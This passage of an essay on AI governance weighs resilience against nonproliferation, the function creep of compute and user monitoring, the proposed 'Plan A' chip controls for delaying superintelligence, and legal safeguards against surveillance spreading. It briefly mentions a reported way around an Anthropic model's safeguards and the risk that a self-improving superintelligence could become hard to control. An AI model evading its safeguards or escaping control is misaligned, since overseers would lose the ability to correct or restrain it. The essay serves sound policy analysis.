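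Those narrow measures also show how a government might avoid the fourth step. Someone who uses an AI model to design a virus still needs DNA, equipment and skill to make it, so officials can watch the suppliers even if the model runs on a laptop. A cyberattack needs little more than a computer, so defenders have to fix flaws in their software before attackers can exploit them.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

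The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want governments to rely on defences like these. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue for strengthening resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm, through early warning systems, better cyberdefence and protection for whistleblowers. They reject nonproliferation, in which they include licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing model weights. They expect enforcement to need "increasingly draconian measures" as training gets cheaper.

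Their other objection, which would apply even if enforcement were easy, is that restricting AI to a few companies concentrates power and creates single points of failure. When many products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread in the 2000s.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that publishing models and encouraging competition would help society adapt if AI develops like earlier technologies, but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The journalist Derek Thompson pressed them on that possibility in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that AI's economic effects have looked normal so far, but asked what would happen if AI began to improve itself.

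In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan challenge anyone who wants emergency powers to say whether they would restrict published weights, require approval for every new model, or stop researchers from moving between countries. They expect that supporters who can't say where they would stop will demand more as AI becomes more capable. The challenge is fair, and a plan for controlling AI should say where its controls would stop.

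Resilience has its own problems, some of which its advocates concede. It needs money and cooperation from many agencies, and the US government has done little so far. Even generous help can overwhelm the people who have to use it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes how Anthropic reported software flaws to the people who maintain the code. As of an update on 22 May 2026, only 75 had been patched, and several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough.

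Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, takes a position between the two camps. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she imagines a world where building a bomb takes less uranium each year. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She thinks trying to keep a fixed AI capability from terrorists permanently would likewise mean investigating more and more people.

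Toner still favours short delays. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer, which defenders can use to secure power grids or stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends adaptation as a complement to controls that become less feasible as the number of developers grows. But the buffer may be too short. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months, and a universal flu vaccine, one of Toner's examples, would take far longer. Toner admits that if AI advances very quickly, adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe.

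Her argument doesn't cover limits on the most advanced systems at any given time, since developers need huge data centres to build those. This exception helps the case for a temporary slowdown more than the case for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because any capability level set by the ban would also get cheaper to reach.

### Function creep

Monitoring can also spread without any new danger, because officials find it useful. Civil liberties writers call this function creep, the spread of a monitoring power to purposes or people it was not created for. Bank reporting is the clearest example among the four older regimes. Compute controls might spread in the same way, and Ansari cites warnings that oppressive officials could misuse a register of chips. He thinks better engineering alone can't remove the conflict with privacy.

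Events in June 2026 show how quickly AI controls can reach users. Amazon told the White House about a way around the safeguards on Fable, an Anthropic model, and the government responded by putting export controls on Fable and a second model, Mythos. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the controls covered all foreign nationals, and compliance was so complex that Anthropic withdrew both products entirely. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to find out which of its users were foreign. Lawfare reported that officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

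The other case began with a mass shooting in Canada in February that killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the killer's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, and the company decided against it. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should report users to the police, according to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). OpenAI already checked conversations for misuse of its product, and it was now under pressure to supply leads to the police, as banks do. Function creep often begins with reasonable requests like this one, which many people would support.

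Controls on AI would not inevitably widen into general surveillance. Kapoor and Narayanan point to encryption controls, which the US government largely abandoned, and to a 1995 Senate bill whose first draft would have criminalised putting any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

### The argument over Plan A

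In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a proposal detailed enough to test against these fears. It recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Eventually either country could halt the chips remotely. Critics called the plan Orwellian.

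Astral Codex Ten replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax this way, by registering and inspecting factories and pharmacies, without becoming a police state. The post says the plan would put much stricter rules on the chip industry and stop companies from training new models for open release. If production of consumer hardware reached about twice its present level, governments might have to tax it or make manufacturers redesign chips so they couldn't train AI. Nobody would search private computers for old models. The post largely meets Kapoor and Narayanan's demand for stated limits.

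The comparison with medicines is less reassuring than it looks, because drug controls also monitor patients. As the post mentions, pharmacies record each sale of a controlled drug in a database that doctors can search. Oregon required a court order before police could see its database, but in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal drug agents could use their own subpoenas instead.

Plan A's exemption for ordinary computers may also weaken with time. By its estimate, someone would have to link 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which nobody could do in secret. But if better methods cut the computing needed threefold a year, the cautious rate used earlier, matching that model four years later would take

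$$\frac{5\%}{3^4} \approx 0.06\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10\%}{3^4} \approx 0.12\%$$

of those devices. Plan A would also make companies publish the research behind their models, so improved methods would reach people trying to evade the limit. Linking even 0.06% of the world's devices would be very difficult, but the safety margin is much smaller than the original estimate suggests.

Controls might also have to extend to researchers and money that move abroad. In March 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asked whether a pause agreed only by the United States and China would require limits on foreign investment, and whether the government would have to revoke AI researchers' passports to keep them from working elsewhere (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, 2026). He noted that both measures are common in autocracies. Bringing more countries into the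 agreement would reduce the need for either. The 2022 chip controls offer a milder model, since they require Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories but leave them free to travel.

### Acting early or waiting for a crisis

Supporters of early controls argue that delay could produce more surveillance. Bostrom suggests that a well-intentioned system begun in calm times might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one begun in a crisis. Leicht (2026) similarly warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that policymakers will later adopt a flawed mechanism for slowing AI if nobody designs a good one now. The improvised export controls of June 2026 support this view, because they applied to every foreign user and lasted only weeks.

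But a modest system can also become the foundation for a larger one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then cap the share they use to make models more capable, at 15% in one version. Larsen and Dean estimate that this would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by about a year, and they want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

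That would widen the controls considerably, though they would still be aimed at companies. The effect on ordinary people depends on what information the early system collects. A database of every cloud customer would give a future government a list of people to investigate, but it couldn't use a register of data-centre chips to read anyone's messages.

Governments also have to choose between acting early and waiting for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepts part of this, saying that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. Astral Codex Ten expects governments to adopt the plan only when the danger is obvious, perhaps in 2028 or 2029. But Bostrom warns that some dangers might leave only hours or days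 to respond, and inspection equipment takes years to develop. Governments could partly avoid this choice by developing the equipment now and deciding later whether to use it, although Bostrom concedes that even an unused surveillance system makes oppression more likely.

### Safeguards against widening

The most direct safeguard is to exempt ordinary computers from the controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) recommends excluding consumer devices and chips that aren't designed for AI. If Congress wrote that exemption into law, a regulator couldn't remove it without another vote in Congress. Governments then couldn't control what people run at home and would have to prepare for it in other ways.

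A law can also limit monitoring to a narrow purpose. The American chemical weapons law does this partly by keeping environmental and workplace-safety officials off inspection teams. The limit appears to have held, but it has faced little pressure because few other agencies need what chemical inspectors learn. The Bank Secrecy Act, by contrast, already had a broad purpose in 1970, and Congress widened it in 2001 to include intelligence work against terrorism.

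Rules that limit information to its original purpose tend to fail when the information is valuable. In the 1990s, UN weapons inspectors had wide access in Iraq to find banned weapons, but US officials admitted in 1999 that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. Bank data was also supposed to be protected, but the Treasury's own audit found gaps in the protections. Intelligence agencies would be at least as interested in records of AI training runs.

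Expiry dates have a poor record in American law. The main export control law lapsed in 2001, but presidents kept the controls going by renewing a declaration of national emergency until Congress passed a permanent law in 2018. The financial part of the USA PATRIOT Act gave Congress a fast way to end it from October 2004, but Congress repealed that clause in December of that year. The thirteen-year limit on inspections under the INF Treaty held, however, and Russian inspectors left Utah in 2001. One difference is that extending a treaty takes the other side's consent, while a government can usually extend its own powers alone.

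Independent courts have helped limit government monitoring where the law gives them a role. An American chemical company can require inspectors to get a warrant, though companies seem to do this rarely. Bank customers and exporters have much weaker rights to challenge the government in court, although Bernstein's lawsuit against encryption export controls partly succeeded. An AI law would need to let both cloud customers and the companies that serve them challenge monitoring.

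Published statistics are the easiest safeguard to keep because they require little of officials. Britain publishes yearly figures on its chemical inspections, and FinCEN publishes them on the reports banks file. Critics have used such figures to question the value of bank reporting, but the threshold for reporting cash transactions still hasn't changed. The figures would be more useful if agencies also had to publish what the monitoring achieved, and if Congress had to vote on whether to continue the monitoring when results were poor.

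Some checks reveal only whether a party complied. The limited sample analysis at chemical plants works this way. An information barrier would do the same for warheads, but no treaty has yet relied on one. This kind of limit may last longer than a legal promise because inspectors never receive the extra information, but it still depends on who can change the equipment. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", under which several independent parties would have to agree before a surveillance system could operate. Under Plan A, by contrast, either government on its own could halt the chips with a remote switch, which discourages cheating but doesn't protect the people who depend on the data centre.

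### States without independent courts

Most of these safeguards depend on a legislature that can refuse the government, a judge who can rule against it, or journalists who can publish what they find. Nuclear and chemical inspections work without such checks because inspectors collect little information about ordinary people. A rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers is much riskier in a country where dissidents have no such protection.

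The United Arab Emirates may be an early test. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner discussed reports that the country would receive hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, and said that it bans political parties and holds mass trials of dissidents. If foreign governments required its data centres to record who uses those chips, its own security services could probably demand the same records.

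Some autocracies already watch their citizens so closely that a list of cloud customers would add little to what they know. International rules can still give a government an excuse for new powers. In December 2020, Turkey passed a law against financing weapons of mass destruction, citing the standards of the Financial Action Task Force. The law also let the interior minister suspend officials of charities and other associations if they faced terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors have often brought against the government's critics.

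An agreement between the United States and China would give one such state a large role in running the system. In comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of Plan A, a supporter argues that a group of governments that includes real democracies is far less dangerous than a single global dictator. A sceptic replies that China would object to any arrangement in which other members could outvote it. An agreement could avoid some of this danger by having international inspectors count chips in every country while leaving users' identities out of the shared records.
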